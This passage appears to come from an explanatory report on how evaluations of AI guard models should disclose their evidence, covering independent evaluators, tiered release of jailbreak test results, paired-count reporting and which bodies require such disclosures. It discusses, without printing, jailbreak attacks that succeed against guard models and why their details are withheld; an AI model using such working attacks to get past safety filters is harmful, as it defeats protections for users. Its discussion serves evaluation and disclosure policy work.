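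Independent evaluators can inspect evidence that isn't public. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic is giving METR staff access similar to its own employees' and expects METR to publish its conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

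Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this approach is limited because safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Her subject is the risk of losing control of AI, but the argument also applies to guard models. An auditor can confirm one ranking, but other researchers can't learn from mistakes in it without seeing the evidence.

Publishing successful attacks can cause harm, so ISED recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system. Young withheld the detailed attack templates because of this risk, but could still publish the verdicts on the new prompts, identifying each prompt by number instead of its text.

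Publishing each guard's verdicts on public jailbreak prompts is riskier, because it would amount to listing the attacks that work against that guard. It is safer to publish, for each pair of guards, how many items only the first got right and how many only the second got right. For ten guards, that is 90 numbers, which are enough for every paired test.

Long checklists are easy to ignore. Filling in Kaur's template for Young's ten guards and 21 prompt categories would take 4,620 entries (22 × 10 × 21). The list of ten has to be filled in only once per comparison, although some entries contain several figures. Software can also do part of the work. Mozilla.ai's, for example, blocks comparisons of mismatched scores.

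### Who already requires any of this

No conference, funder or public body appears to require all ten disclosures. Beyer and colleagues credit the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR with starting to include reproducibility standards in their guidelines. They want more conferences to do so and to set mandatory rules for each research area, because authors are less likely to take general advice seriously. They also want reviewers to reject papers that break these rules.

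Governments have mostly issued guidance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to an international network whose members include Canada, Japan, Kenya and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) announced that the network had completed its first best-practice document. ISED's list comes from a related series of posts by network members. ISED also refers evaluators to a US government report template, but warns that rigid rules could encourage gaming.

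According to Anthropic, AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 2026 agreement, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge relates to the ninth disclosure but doesn't require anyone to publish counts or error rates.

Funders can also set conditions before a test begins. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Applicants should define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and measure both harm and over-refusal.
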